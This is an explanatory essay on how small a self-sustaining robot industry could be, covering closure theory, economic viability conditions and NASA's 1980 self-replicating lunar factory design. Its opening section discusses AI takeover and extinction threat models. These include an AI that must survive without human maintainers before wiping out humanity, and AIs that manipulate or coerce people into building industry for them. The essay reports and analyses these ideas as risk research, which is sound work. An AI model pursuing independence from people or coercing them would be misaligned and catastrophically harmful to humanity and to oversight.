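# The smallest robot industry that could sustain an AI without human labor

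## What it would mean for machines to manage without people

A self-sustaining robot industry would mine and refine its own raw materials, generate its own electricity, make its own parts and computer chips, and repair and rebuild itself, all without human labor. No one has built one, and no one knows how small one could be. Engineers took up the question decades ago because a factory that could copy itself on the Moon would save the cost of launching most of its equipment from Earth. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence ask what would have to keep running for an AI to survive if all people disappeared.

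An AI model runs on chips in a data center, and the chips need electricity and cooling. A gas-fired power station can supply the electricity, but it needs gas, which arrives through pipelines whose compressors need power and upkeep. Transformers burn out, pumps wear and chips fail, and people do nearly all of the repair work today. Without people, robots would have to do it, and robots also need power, parts and repair. Since all of this equipment eventually breaks, the industry must also include factories that make replacements, and the machines inside those factories.

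Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term "self-sufficient" for the condition in which this list is complete and no people are needed. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post of January 5, describes a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself "indefinitely", meaning until the AIs neared hard physical limits, even if all humans died overnight.

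The definition covers equipment as well as intelligence. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines an AI that could run the whole chain through robots, in a world where people still build and maintain the power plants by hand. If everyone died, that AI might not get enough robots to the plants before the grid failed, though she allows that it might find a creative workaround. She accepts that her milestone depends on whether the robots are already in place, because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as AI can do the work. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how replaceable the last few people are.

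Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a similar test as his working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. According to Coinlive's report of his post on X, an AI is AGI if it could carry on civilization independently after all humans vanished, provided it had a robot body. Buterin concedes that this is very hard to measure. His test also gives the AI its body from the start, whereas Cotra's depends on where the bodies come from and what replaces them when they wear out.

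The size of the necessary industry matters to arguments about human extinction because an AI that killed its workforce too early would end itself. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, lists four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. One of them, in The Sociable's summary, is the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. This requirement is a greater obstacle to extinction than to takeover. Cotra points out that AI systems might control the world while still relying on people for physical work, or might manipulate or coerce people into building the industry for them. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry.

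### Running, replacing and growing

At minimum, an AI without people could run the existing equipment until it wore out. Robots would operate the power plants, clear faults and replace failed units with spares. They would not need to mine or manufacture anything except fuel. This would work until the spares ran out for any one essential part, which might happen while most of the equipment was still in good order. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that AIs could distill themselves, that is, train smaller models to imitate them, and so fit more copies onto the same hardware. Distillation could also extend this period by keeping the same number of copies running as chips failed, but she expects gains of this sort to run out.

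Replacing what wears out is much more demanding. For chips alone, Cotra's chain runs from high-purity quartz mines to silicon wafers, then to the lithography machines that print circuits onto the wafers, and those machines wear out too. Making a few hundred chips takes much the same kinds of equipment as making millions, so an AI with modest needs might still require a large industrial base.

The industry can grow only if it builds equipment faster than it loses it. Suppose that equipment lasts *L* years on average, and that the industry takes *T* years, called its replication time, to build as much equipment as it already has. Each year it builds roughly 1/*T* of its stock and loses roughly 1/*L*. If *T* is longer than *L*, the industry keeps shrinking, however well the AI manages it. If the two are equal, it stays the same size. If *T* is shorter, it grows by about 1/*T* − 1/*L* a year.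 With an equipment life of 20 years and a replication time of 10, for example, it would grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years.

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency includes growth, since it requires more copies. An industry of constant size could keep an AI running without meeting that definition, so the smallest industry that could sustain an AI would have to do somewhat less. The difference is smaller than it looks, because such an industry would still face most of the problems she lists under growth, only later. They include finding new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones run out, coping with heat and pollution from the industry itself, and guarding against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, in which disturbances from the Sun can damage power grids. Even without growth, mines would run out, and over centuries the industry would have to invent replacements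 for some of its methods.

### How much automation survival requires

In a separate post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also proposes measuring how far machines have taken over a sector by how much of its output would disappear if nobody could work in it. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but if people could do no farm work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would still starve.

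She uses *adequacy* for the point at which the loss from removing people first falls below 100%, when machines can barely produce something on their own. *Parity* comes when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner can only hold back a strong computer. The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Removing machines from farming might reduce the harvest by well over 90%, while removing people eliminates it.

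Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power plants. An AI needs only adequacy in production to survive. Parity and supremacy depend on what human workers contribute, and in this scenario there are none. A model that nobody improves will still run, so research can wait too, at least until some material runs short and the industry needs a new method.

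Taken literally, Cotra's definition of adequacy is slightly too weak, because any output above zero meets it, while survival takes enough output to replace losses. Suppose chip production fell by 99% when people vanished. If chips lasted as long as before, the remaining 1% could eventually support about 1% of the present stock, which might be plenty for an AI that no longer had customers. But that works only if every plant in the supply chain can run at a hundredth of its former output, and people designed many of those plants for enormous volumes. The minimum size therefore depends in large part on whether industry can shrink in this way.

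It would also be hard to tell when machines had reached adequacy. Cotra observes that no company would hand its AI research over to AIs when they could only barely manage it, so nobody would test whether they could. The owners of power plants and chip factories have even less reason to test machines by running their plants without workers.

### What "smallest" can mean

Studies measure the smallest possible industry in different ways. Space engineers usually count tons of equipment, because they pay to launch every kilogram. The best-known figure is the 100-ton starting package in a 1980 NASA design. But weight is a poor guide to difficulty. A data center's chips weigh far less than its concrete and steel, and they are far harder to make. The number of different kinds of parts is a better guide, since ten tons of identical bricks need one production line and ten tons of instruments might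 need hundreds.

Economists can count the industries involved using input-output tables, which officially record what each industry buys from every other. The total depends on how finely the statisticians divide the economy, and a single row for chemicals may cover thousands of products. It is also hard to say which parts of the economy belong to an AI's industry. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, the moderator, Clara Collier, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that she expects general-purpose robots to take on the many obscure upstream jobs that nobody would bother to automate one at a time.

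A count of robots is informative only if we also know what each robot can do and how long it lasts. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because one motor in its elbow has worn out. An industry that depended on such robots would need many spare robots and a large repair trade.

The last measure is the number of people the system still needs. It falls to zero only at full self-sufficiency, but Cotra thinks weaker milestones, such as an AI population that depends on a given number of people, may matter more for policy. She also wants to know whether those people would need expertise or could follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece. Lee doubts that the number would drop quickly, because a robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the remaining 1%, for example at a mine in Chile.

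None of these measures counts knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the skill belongs to people who have learned how one particular machine behaves. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on that work because it pays to automate it, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

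### One worn bearing

A power station shows how a small gap in one measure can stop everything. The shaft of a large steam turbine weighs many tons and turns thousands of times a minute. It rides on a film of oil inside bearings lined with a few millimetres of soft metal, often a tin alloy. When the lining wears, the shaft begins to vibrate, and the control system shuts the turbine down before the vibration wrecks it.

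Suppose that robots can make everything in a 20,000-ton power station except 50 kilograms of bearing lining, which means they can make more than 99.999% of it by weight. They might be unable to make the lining because they lack one small industry, tin smelting, or one person who knows how to cast the lining and align the shaft. More robots would not help. Once the spare linings run out, the station stops, and so do the robots that charge from it. A second station of the same design would only delay this, since its bearings wear out too.

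The AI might get around the problem by trying a different alloy, running a cruder turbine, or replacing turbines with solar panels. Substitutions like these are the main reason to think that a minimal industry could be much simpler than the present one, but they make it worse on the other measures. For instance, plain bronze bushings are easier to make than precision ball bearings, but in many machines they waste more energy and wear faster, so the industry needs fewer kinds of factory but more energy and replacement parts.

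### Closure, vitamin parts and seeds

The power station lacks *closure*, the ability of a machine system to make everything it is built from and runs on. Most designs have only partial closure, which designers usually express as a percentage of mass. A system that can make 95 of every 100 kilograms of its own equipment has 95% closure. The components it cannot make are called *vitamin parts*, after the substances that an animal needs in small amounts and has to get from its food. The bearing lining is a vitamin part, and in most designs so are chips.

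With no people left to supply vitamin parts, the industry would have to draw them from a stockpile, which would run out much sooner if the industry grew. A stock that would cover thirty years of replacements at constant size would last about four and a half years if the industry doubled every year, even before counting the parts used to build the new machines.

A *seed* is the initial set of machines from which a larger industry is meant to grow. It can be far smaller than that industry, and it does not need full closure at first if someone supplies its vitamin parts until it has built the machines to make them. Claiming that a 100-ton seed would work is therefore a weaker claim than saying a 100-ton industry could run without people. An AI that outlived humanity on Earth would not have to start from a small seed, because it would inherit the world's mines, factories, warehouses and scrap.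 It could live off these for years or perhaps decades, but it would need an industry with full closure by the time the last irreplaceable part wore out.

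## The theory of closure: when a set of machines can rebuild itself

A self-made industry can last only if its machines can build things as complicated as themselves. Otherwise each generation would be cruder than the last, until the industry failed. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has sometimes produced more complicated ones. Full closure still seems doubtful for machines, because a factory is usually much bigger and more complicated than whatever it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann explained the reasoning behind this doubt in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B, as well as the mechanisms that read the description and carry it out, so A should be more complicated than B. Since living things reproduce without becoming simpler, this reasoning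 must go wrong somewhere.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann imagined a machine afloat in a reservoir of loose parts, with plenty of each of about a dozen kinds. The machine carries a coded description of something to build, which later writers usually picture as a tape. It has three units. The constructor reads the tape and builds whatever it describes, and the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The control unit runs the constructor first and then the copier, puts the duplicate tape into the new machine, and sets it loose. If the tape describes all three units, the new machine is identical to the old one, tape included, and can repeat the process. A small constructor can also build something larger than itself, because a longer tape supplies the extra complexity.

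The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. The tape therefore does not need to describe itself, which would require a description of that description, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they both translate into proteins and copy for their offspring.

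*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes how the floating machine would work. The machine picks up a part with its arm, checks whether the tape calls for it, drops it back into the "sea" if not, and tries again. Von Neumann never worked this version out in mathematical detail. His proof concerns a more abstract model, a checkerboard on which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbors. A pattern of squares on this board can act as a constructor, extending an arm into an empty region and building a copy of itself there. With its tape, the pattern takes up roughly 200,000 squares, according to *From Idea to Reality*, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

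The proof shows that it is logically possible for a machine to build another machine as complicated as itself, provided that the parts are available.

### Where the parts come from

The parts in the reservoir are supplied ready-made, as Freitas and Gilbreath point out, and they are already fairly sophisticated. Von Neumann chose this deliberately. He treated each part as a black box with known behavior and set aside what was inside it. *From Idea to Reality* reproduces his warning that the problem disappears if the parts are too large, and that the designer gets lost in detail before reaching it if they are too small.

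The NASA team gave an extreme example of parts that are too large. In a row of industrial robots, one works and the others are each complete except for a fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbor, which starts up. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but nearly all of the work happened in the factory that built the row.

To compare such cases, Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring a replication task by the length of the shortest program that could carry it out. They give about a million bits for von Neumann's checkerboard machine and up to a trillion for a factory that starts from lunar soil. Both figures are rough, but they suggest how much harder replication is when a machine must make its parts from raw material instead of being given them.

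Von Neumann's design also has no fuel supply and no way to maintain itself. A machine on the checkerboard cannot examine an arbitrary square to find out its state, so it can do little to find damage in another machine. In the 1970s Richard Laing partly solved this problem by showing that a machine could in principle inspect itself piece by piece and build a copy from what it found. It could also diagnose some of its own faults by comparing its present structure with its original description.

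Von Neumann believed that a machine shop could in principle copy any machine, given enough time and raw materials, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). His proof does not show this, because it starts from finished parts. George Friedman, an engineering professor and research director of the Space Studies Institute, complained that people kept assuring him self-replication was easy because von Neumann had already supplied the "blueprint" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3*). The blueprint lacks closure, a problem that the computer scientist Michael Arbib was already calling the "fixed point problem of components" in 1969, according to *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of the same history as *From Idea to Reality*.

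### Kinds of closure

A factory has parts closure if it can make every one of its own parts, down to the last screw. Freitas and Gilbreath set three broader requirements. Matter closure means that the system can do all the work on materials needed to build itself, from mining to assembly. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power in the right forms. Information closure means that it can direct the whole process itself. A lunar factory that people on Earth operate by remote control could have matter and energy closure but lack information closure. If an AI directs the industry, information closure also depends on matter closure, because the AI's chips wear out and the industry must be able to replace them.

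A factory with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight. If nothing could enter it, it would have to break the laws of thermodynamics to copy itself.

Freitas and Merkle argue that computer viruses already prove full information closure possible, since they spread with nobody directing them. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a virus copies itself inside computers that people have built and powered, much as the robot with the fuse relies on its finished neighbors. Directing a steelworks is also much harder than copying a file.

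For each part of a factory, the NASA team then asked whether the system could make every kind of thing it needs (qualitative closure), make enough of each (quantitative closure), and make them fast enough (throughput closure). A workshop that makes its own drill bits has qualitative closure for drill bits if it can make every type it uses. If it wears out 110 bits while making 100, it lacks quantitative closure. Even if it could eventually make enough bits, it lacks throughput closure if they wear out faster than it can replace them.

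A closure figure of 96% by mass may not show whether a system can make enough of what it needs, or make it fast enough. The Tukey ratio, another measure in the NASA report, at least accounts for time. It divides the mass of outside supplies in a given period by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate in that period, so full closure gives a ratio of zero.

Closure also depends on what the factory is supposed to make. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, which Ford began building in 1918. Ford brought in iron ore, coal and rubber from its own mines and plantations, made steel, glass, tires and engines on site, and sent out finished cars. This was close to full closure for a car, but a factory that can rebuild itself must also make its furnaces, presses and machine tools, and the machines that make those.

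To reach closure, designers list everything the factory needs, compare the list with what it can make, and add machines to make the missing items. But the factory can't make some of the new machines' parts either. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it uses each letter. Correcting one number changes how that number is spelled, which may make the counts of several other letters wrong. The NASA team's procedure repeats these steps until nothing is missing, then runs again to remove any machines the factory does not need.

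### Does the list of parts end?

This search could go on forever, but Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition under which it stops. Suppose that the equipment for making one kind of part requires, on average, *r* kinds of part not already on the list. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the list grows without limit, and no finite factory can have full closure. If *r* is below 1, each round adds fewer new kinds than the one before, and the list eventually stops growing.

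That length is easy to work out if *r* stays constant. Starting from *N* kinds of part, the first round adds *rN*, the next adds *r*²*N*, and so on, which makes the total

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *r*).

A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends with 5,000 if *r* is 0.8, 20,000 if *r* is 0.95, and 50,000 if *r* is 0.98. The final number is therefore very sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to 1, and the NASA argument does not provide a value of *r* for any real industry.

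In practice *r* would change as the design went on. The first machines on the list need many new parts, such as motors, bearings and seals. Later machines can reuse these parts, so they add fewer new ones. A designer can lower *r* further by using one size of bolt everywhere, or by choosing processes that share equipment. One demanding part can raise it again, as when a chip needs ultra-pure chemicals and each chemical needs its own plant.

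Two NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued in 1980 that the list must end somewhere. As Freitas and Gilbreath report it, the engineers imagined taking every existing machine apart. The pile of parts would be enormous but finite, with many parts identical and many others belonging to common families, such as shafts, motors and wiring. A finite number of parts takes a finite number of operations to make. The engineers thought there would be fewer operations than parts, since one machine can often make several kinds, and fewer machines than operations. So a finite set of machines can make everything in the pile, including its own parts. The same reasoning covers materials, since their number is also finite and one process often yields several, such as silicon and oxygen.

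The claim that there are fewer operations than parts is a generalization about factories and could fail in some cases, since one crankshaft may need forging, turning, heat treatment and grinding. But the conclusion does not depend on this claim, because if there are finitely many parts and each needs finitely many operations, the total number of operations is finite.

A finite set of machines can still be very large. The set that can make the parts of every machine in the world might be as large as the world's present industry. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

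### Existing factories as proof

Freitas and Merkle quote a shorter argument from Friedman, who called it an "existence proof". The factories of the United States, as a system, must be able to produce more factories, or the existing ones could not have been built. American factories import many of their machines, so the world's factories are a better example. With that change, the argument shows that a set of machines can produce its own replacements when people operate it.

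An industry with full closure need not be any larger than the present world economy, at least while people do the work. This comparison sets no lower limit, because nobody designed the world economy to be small. Much of it exists to give consumers a choice of products, and many of its factories duplicate one another.

People also work in those factories. Some critics object that such an economy proves little about closure, since it would stop when its workers died unless they had children. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day eliminate aging, and an economy could then run indefinitely with workers who never reproduced. They also argue that an economy that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or machines control it.

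Neither reply helps an industry that has no people. The first still needs workers, even if they never age. The second is reasonable as a definition of matter closure, but it leaves information closure unproven because people are supplying the information. Factory workers also do physical work, such as clearing jams, threading cables and fitting hoses by hand. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a symbiotic organism of humans and machines, and nobody has seen the machines reproduce without the humans.

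Taking people out would also remove the need for much of what the economy makes, so the industry could do without farms, clothing factories and hospitals. Whether it would be smaller overall depends on how much equipment and energy the robots would need in comparison, which cannot be determined from Friedman's argument.

### Making more than it uses up

*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) states the problem without reference to any particular technology. Let the rule *G* give the machines, *G*(*M*, *R*), that a set of machines *M* can produce from resources *R*. *M* is self-replicating if *G*(*M*, *R*) = *M* for some *R*. A seed is any part of *M* that can produce all of it. With a finite list of machines and a complete rule *G*, a computer could find the cheapest seed by tracing every route from one combination of machines to another. But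 fifty kinds of machine form about 10¹⁵ combinations, and no engineer has a complete rule *G* for a real industry. The only seed might also be the full set.

When output is proportional to input, the condition for closure can be written using matrices. Economists had developed a similar condition decades earlier to test whether an economy's industries together produce more of each good than they use up.

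A simple example is an economy with two products, metal and tools, each measured in its own units. Ore and sunlight are free. Making a unit of metal uses up 0.2 units of metal and 0.4 of tools. Making a unit of tools uses up 0.3 of metal and 0.1 of tools. The input matrix *A* has a row for each input and a column for each product, so its rows are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1).

To make 100 units of each product, this economy uses up 20 + 30 = 50 units of metal and 40 + 10 = 50 units of tools, so it can double every period if it reinvests all of its output. The ratio of inputs to outputs, 0.5, is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. In any economy of this type, the ratio equals the largest eigenvalue when the economy makes its goods in the same proportions in which it uses them up.

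An economy whose largest eigenvalue is below 1 is viable, meaning it can replace everything it uses up and have some left over. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published an equivalent test in 1949. For two products, each industry must use up less than one unit of its own product per unit made, and the amounts the two industries have left, multiplied together, must exceed the amounts they take from each other, multiplied together. Here (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72, which is well above 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the economy uses up all its inputs each period and reinvests everything, it grows each period by a factor of 1 divided by the eigenvalue, which is 2 here.

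Now suppose that making a unit of metal uses up 0.2 units of metal and 0.8 of tools, while making a unit of tools uses up 0.9 of metal and 0.3 of tools. The rows of the matrix are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.3). Making 100 units of each product uses up 110 units of each, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the economy shrinks by about 9% every period until it dies out. Neither industry uses up much of its own output, but metalmaking wears out too many tools and toolmaking consumes too much metal. The economy has full qualitative closure because it makes both of its products, so checking only that the factory can make every part would not reveal the problem.

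Von Neumann had already published a more general model in the 1930s, a decade before his lecture on automata. It allows a choice of production methods and accounts for machines that last for years by treating a year-old machine as a different product from a new one. Under his assumptions, an economy that reinvests all of its output has a maximum steady growth rate, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. Later researchers have calculated it for real economies from national production statistics. The model includes workers only through the goods they consume, so an industry without people would need robots, electricity and spare parts in place of those goods.

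The model is much less useful for finding a minimum size. It assumes that every method of production works equally well at any scale, so an economy a thousandth as large would grow just as fast. But a blast furnace a thousandth of the usual size would not work the same way.

Economic theory can help shorten the list of products, though. In 1960 the economist Piero Sraffa distinguished "basic" goods, which go directly or indirectly into the production of every good, from the rest. Electricity is basic in a modern economy, but perfume is not, so an economy that stopped making perfume could still make everything else. Food is basic if we count what workers eat as an input to their work. In an industry without people, food would no longer be basic, while robots and the chips that control them would become basic if every other industry used them. The classification depends on the production methods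 in use, so a substitute could remove a good from the basic list or add one.

### How far a stock of vitamin parts would go

Preliminary studies of space manufacturing put attainable closure at 90% to 96%. Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, pointed out that 96% closure would reduce the mass sent to the Moon by a factor of 25. The same factor applies to a stockpile on Earth. If vitamin parts make up 4% of the mass of new equipment, 1,000 tons of them are enough for 25,000 tons of equipment.

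But building that much would use up the whole stock. If the equipment lasted ten years on average, the industry would then have to replace 2,500 tons of it a year, which would take another 100 tons of vitamin parts every year. A smaller industry would leave some of the stock for repairs. Let *S* be the stock, *v* the fraction of equipment that consists of vitamin parts, *E* the amount of equipment and *L* its average life. What remains after construction then lasts for *L*(*S*/*vE* − 1) years. With 1,000 tons of vitamin parts, 96% closure and a ten-year life, the results are:

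| Equipment built | Vitamin parts used to build it | Vitamin parts needed each year for replacements | Years until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tons | 1,000 tons | 100 tons | 0 |
| 12,500 tons | 500 tons | 50 tons | 10 |
| 2,500 tons | 100 tons | 10 tons | 90 |

Higher closure has the same effect as a larger stock. A stock of 1,000 tons would be enough to build 100,000 tons of equipment at 99% closure, but only 10,000 tons at 90%.

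The last few percent of closure are the hardest to achieve. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain its chemical elements. If the factory used the mix of 84 elements they estimated for American industry, at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would supply over 90% of the mass. Full closure would take nearly 3,000 kilograms, because some of the elements are so scarce in the soil. Many of these elements occur in much richer ores on Earth, so full closure would require less raw material here.

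Parts can be as troublesome as elements. Chips come first on lists of vitamin parts because, as Friedman noted, producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle estimated that the equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips. A designer who wants to keep the seed light will therefore import chips for as long as possible, even though running out of them would harm an industry without people more than running out of any other part.

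The stockpile arithmetic also treats vitamin parts as interchangeable and counts them by the ton, but a real stock would contain thousands of different items and last only until the first essential one ran out. Rubber seals and some lubricants also deteriorate in storage. Robots could make the stock last longer by reusing working chips from worn-out machines, but this would help only with parts that outlast the equipment around them.

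## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, four members of a NASA study group spent about two months designing a factory meant to have full closure. It would land on the Moon as a 100-ton seed, mine the soil around it, and make its own weight in new equipment every year. The design takes up much of a chapter in the report that Freitas and Gilbreath edited. The team started from the 100-ton figure and then checked whether a factory of that size seemed plausible, so the figure is not a calculated minimum.

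### Origins at NASA

In June 1979, NASA's advisory council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to encourage bolder thinking about the agency's future. One of its eight groups, the Telefactors Working Group, considered what very advanced automation could do in space. As Freitas and Merkle recount, its members thought large space projects cost too much because NASA would have to carry finished machinery from Earth, so they asked what would change if machines could make more machines from local materials. In one example, NASA would land 100 tons of equipment on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells, enough to generate 500 gigawatts. This would take 6,000 years if the equipment made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made copies of itself. The group urged NASA to "identify minimum feasible systems of this type" and to consider laboratory demonstrations.

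Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, spent most of the workshop with this group. That September he told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tons of machinery could grow within 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminum a year. He believed the technology already existed and engineers could develop such a machine in about a decade.

The 1980 summer study brought engineers and scientists to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks. Its leaders informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which were controversial. One team was to work instead on a partly automated factory in orbit, the subject of the chapter *Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982). People could run many of the factory's early operations by remote control. In the third week, Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that someone study full self-replication. Rodger Cliff, Robert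 Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen left the orbital team to do so.

The designers wanted to avoid repeatedly sending construction workers to the Moon. Even a highly automated factory would eventually use up the local ore, wear out or become obsolete, and people would have to go back and rebuild it, at great cost and some danger. A factory that could build its own successor would make those trips unnecessary.

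*Feasibility*, the engineering section of the chapter, describes the team's two designs. In the one by von Tiesenhausen and his colleague Darbro, each factory builds three complete copies of itself and then switches to making useful products. After three generations there would be 40 factories. They expected to need power in the gigawatt range, from solar cells covering tens of square kilometers. Freitas proposed a much smaller seed that would expand outward from its edges. The 100-ton figure and most of the other detailed numbers come from his design.

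### From soil to machines

The seed would arrive folded in a landing pod. Its robots would first put up a temporary solar array and a few radio beacons to navigate by, then level the ground. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight and let it set into slabs of basalt, and other robots would assemble the factory on top. After a year's work the seed would be a disk 120 meters across.

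Mining robots, which resemble front-end loaders, dig soil from a circular pit around the disk and carry it to hoppers at the factory's edge. They dump the factory's slag back along the inner side of the pit, where the paving robots can later cover it as the factory grows outward.

The soil is mostly oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminum and magnesium, bound together in minerals. The main chemical process, acid leaching, breaks down these minerals with hydrofluoric acid. The silicon leaves as a gas and the metals remain as fluoride salts. The plant separates the salts by dissolving them, precipitating them and passing currents through them, then uses sodium to turn them into pure metal. An appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), counts 34 pieces of equipment for this process alone, and 111 pipe junctions that each need at least one valve.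 The acid also corrodes ordinary pipes and tanks, so these would need special steel or a lining of wax or plastic. Other equipment heats the soil to drive off hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, or extracts scarcer elements such as boron and phosphorus.

The metal then goes to the fabrication sector. According to a companion appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, industry uses perhaps 300 distinct techniques for making parts. The team thought that four would probably be enough for the seed to copy itself:

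- Plaster casting makes most of the parts. A casting robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves the shape if it has no pattern, and molten aluminum fills the mold once the plaster has set. The factory then breaks the mold and reuses the plaster. Iron parts need molds of heat-resistant cement, and basalt parts need molds of iron.
- Vapor deposition makes thin sheets. Metal evaporates and condenses on a plaster form, and a laser can slice the sheet into wire.
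- Extrusion draws molten basalt into thread, mainly to insulate the wire.
- Laser machining cuts, welds and smooths the parts that casting leaves too rough, which the team guessed would be about one in ten.

These choices suit the Moon better than Earth. Vapor deposition requires a vacuum, which exists naturally on the Moon but takes pumps to create on Earth. Plaster, however, is harder to use on the Moon because it needs liquid water, so the casting robot would have to work inside a chamber filled with nitrogen.

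Warehouse robots store the finished parts, and assembly robots fit them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots add the new machines to the edge of the factory or use the parts for repairs. A roof of solar cells three or four meters above the ground supplies the electricity. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, schedules everything.

### What the seed weighs

The team estimated the mass and power consumption of each part of a seed that could make 100 tons of its own components in a year:

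| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | none listed |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 | 380 to 11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14 to 20.4 | 0.3 to 345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.08 to 1.15 | 0.08 to 19.6 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 10 |
| Transport vehicles | 1 | 6 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
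| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | none |
| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 | 470 to 11,500 |

The team's nominal figures were 100 tons of mass and 1.7 megawatts of power. These totals exclude the electronics plant, which the team's table lists in brackets at 3 tons and the fabrication appendix lists at 7 tons.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the two sectors that turn soil into parts. The team estimated their mass from earlier studies of space factories rather than designing them machine by machine. It worked out how much plant each earlier factory needed per kilogram of material handled per second, then scaled the results to the lunar factory. For fabrication, the highest estimate is about 150 times the lowest. The lowest, 137 kilograms, comes from a rough allowance for heavy industry with human workers. It can't be right for this design, since the casting robot alone has to keep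 2,600 kilograms of plaster on hand. The team considered the upper end of the range more appropriate. With the highest estimate for fabrication, 20.4 tons, and the low estimate for everything else, the seed would weigh about 83 tons before adding the electronics plant.

The upper power estimate doesn't fit the design either. A disk 120 meters across receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. Cells with 15% efficiency would turn that into about 2.3 megawatts, which covers the nominal 1.7 megawatts but only a fifth of the highest estimate. A chemical plant that needed far more power would add a lot of weight elsewhere, since the roof is already the heaviest item on the low estimates. The team expected the lower power figures to be more accurate, because acid leaching needs much less energy than processes that melt the ore.

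### Why 100 tons

The team chose 100 tons as a trial value for several reasons. NASA could plausibly launch that much, which is roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. The team also considered two earlier estimates. Freitas had described a 433-ton seed for a self-copying interstellar probe, a much harder mission, and the physicist Gerard O'Neill and colleagues had estimated 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could copy themselves only in part. Frosch and the Telefactors group had also been using the 100-ton figure in public, and the team thought a definite weight would help readers picture an unfamiliar idea.

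Only one of the reasons concerns how small the factory could physically be. The team found that many of the seed's components were close to the size below which they would stop shrinking in proportion to the rest. David Criswell, a specialist in lunar resources, told the team that this limit was about 1,000 kilograms for an acid-leach plant. The design uses two such plants of 1,250 kilograms each, one for each half of the factory. If the whole seed were scaled down in proportion, these plants would reach Criswell's limit when the seed weighed 80 tons. A single plant replacing both would reach it at 40 tons.

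Even 40 tons would not be a minimum. Below Criswell's limit, the plant would take up a growing share of the seed's weight and the designers might have to rethink the factory, but it could still work. The team also sized its plants to replicate in one year, which was another trial value. An industry that only had to replace its own losses could take ten years to reproduce its equipment, if the equipment lasted longer than that. It could then manage with about a tenth of the chemical capacity, at least until the plant became too small to work well. The design is therefore a poor guide to the smallest factory that could survive, because the team wanted one that could grow quickly.

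### Eighteen elements

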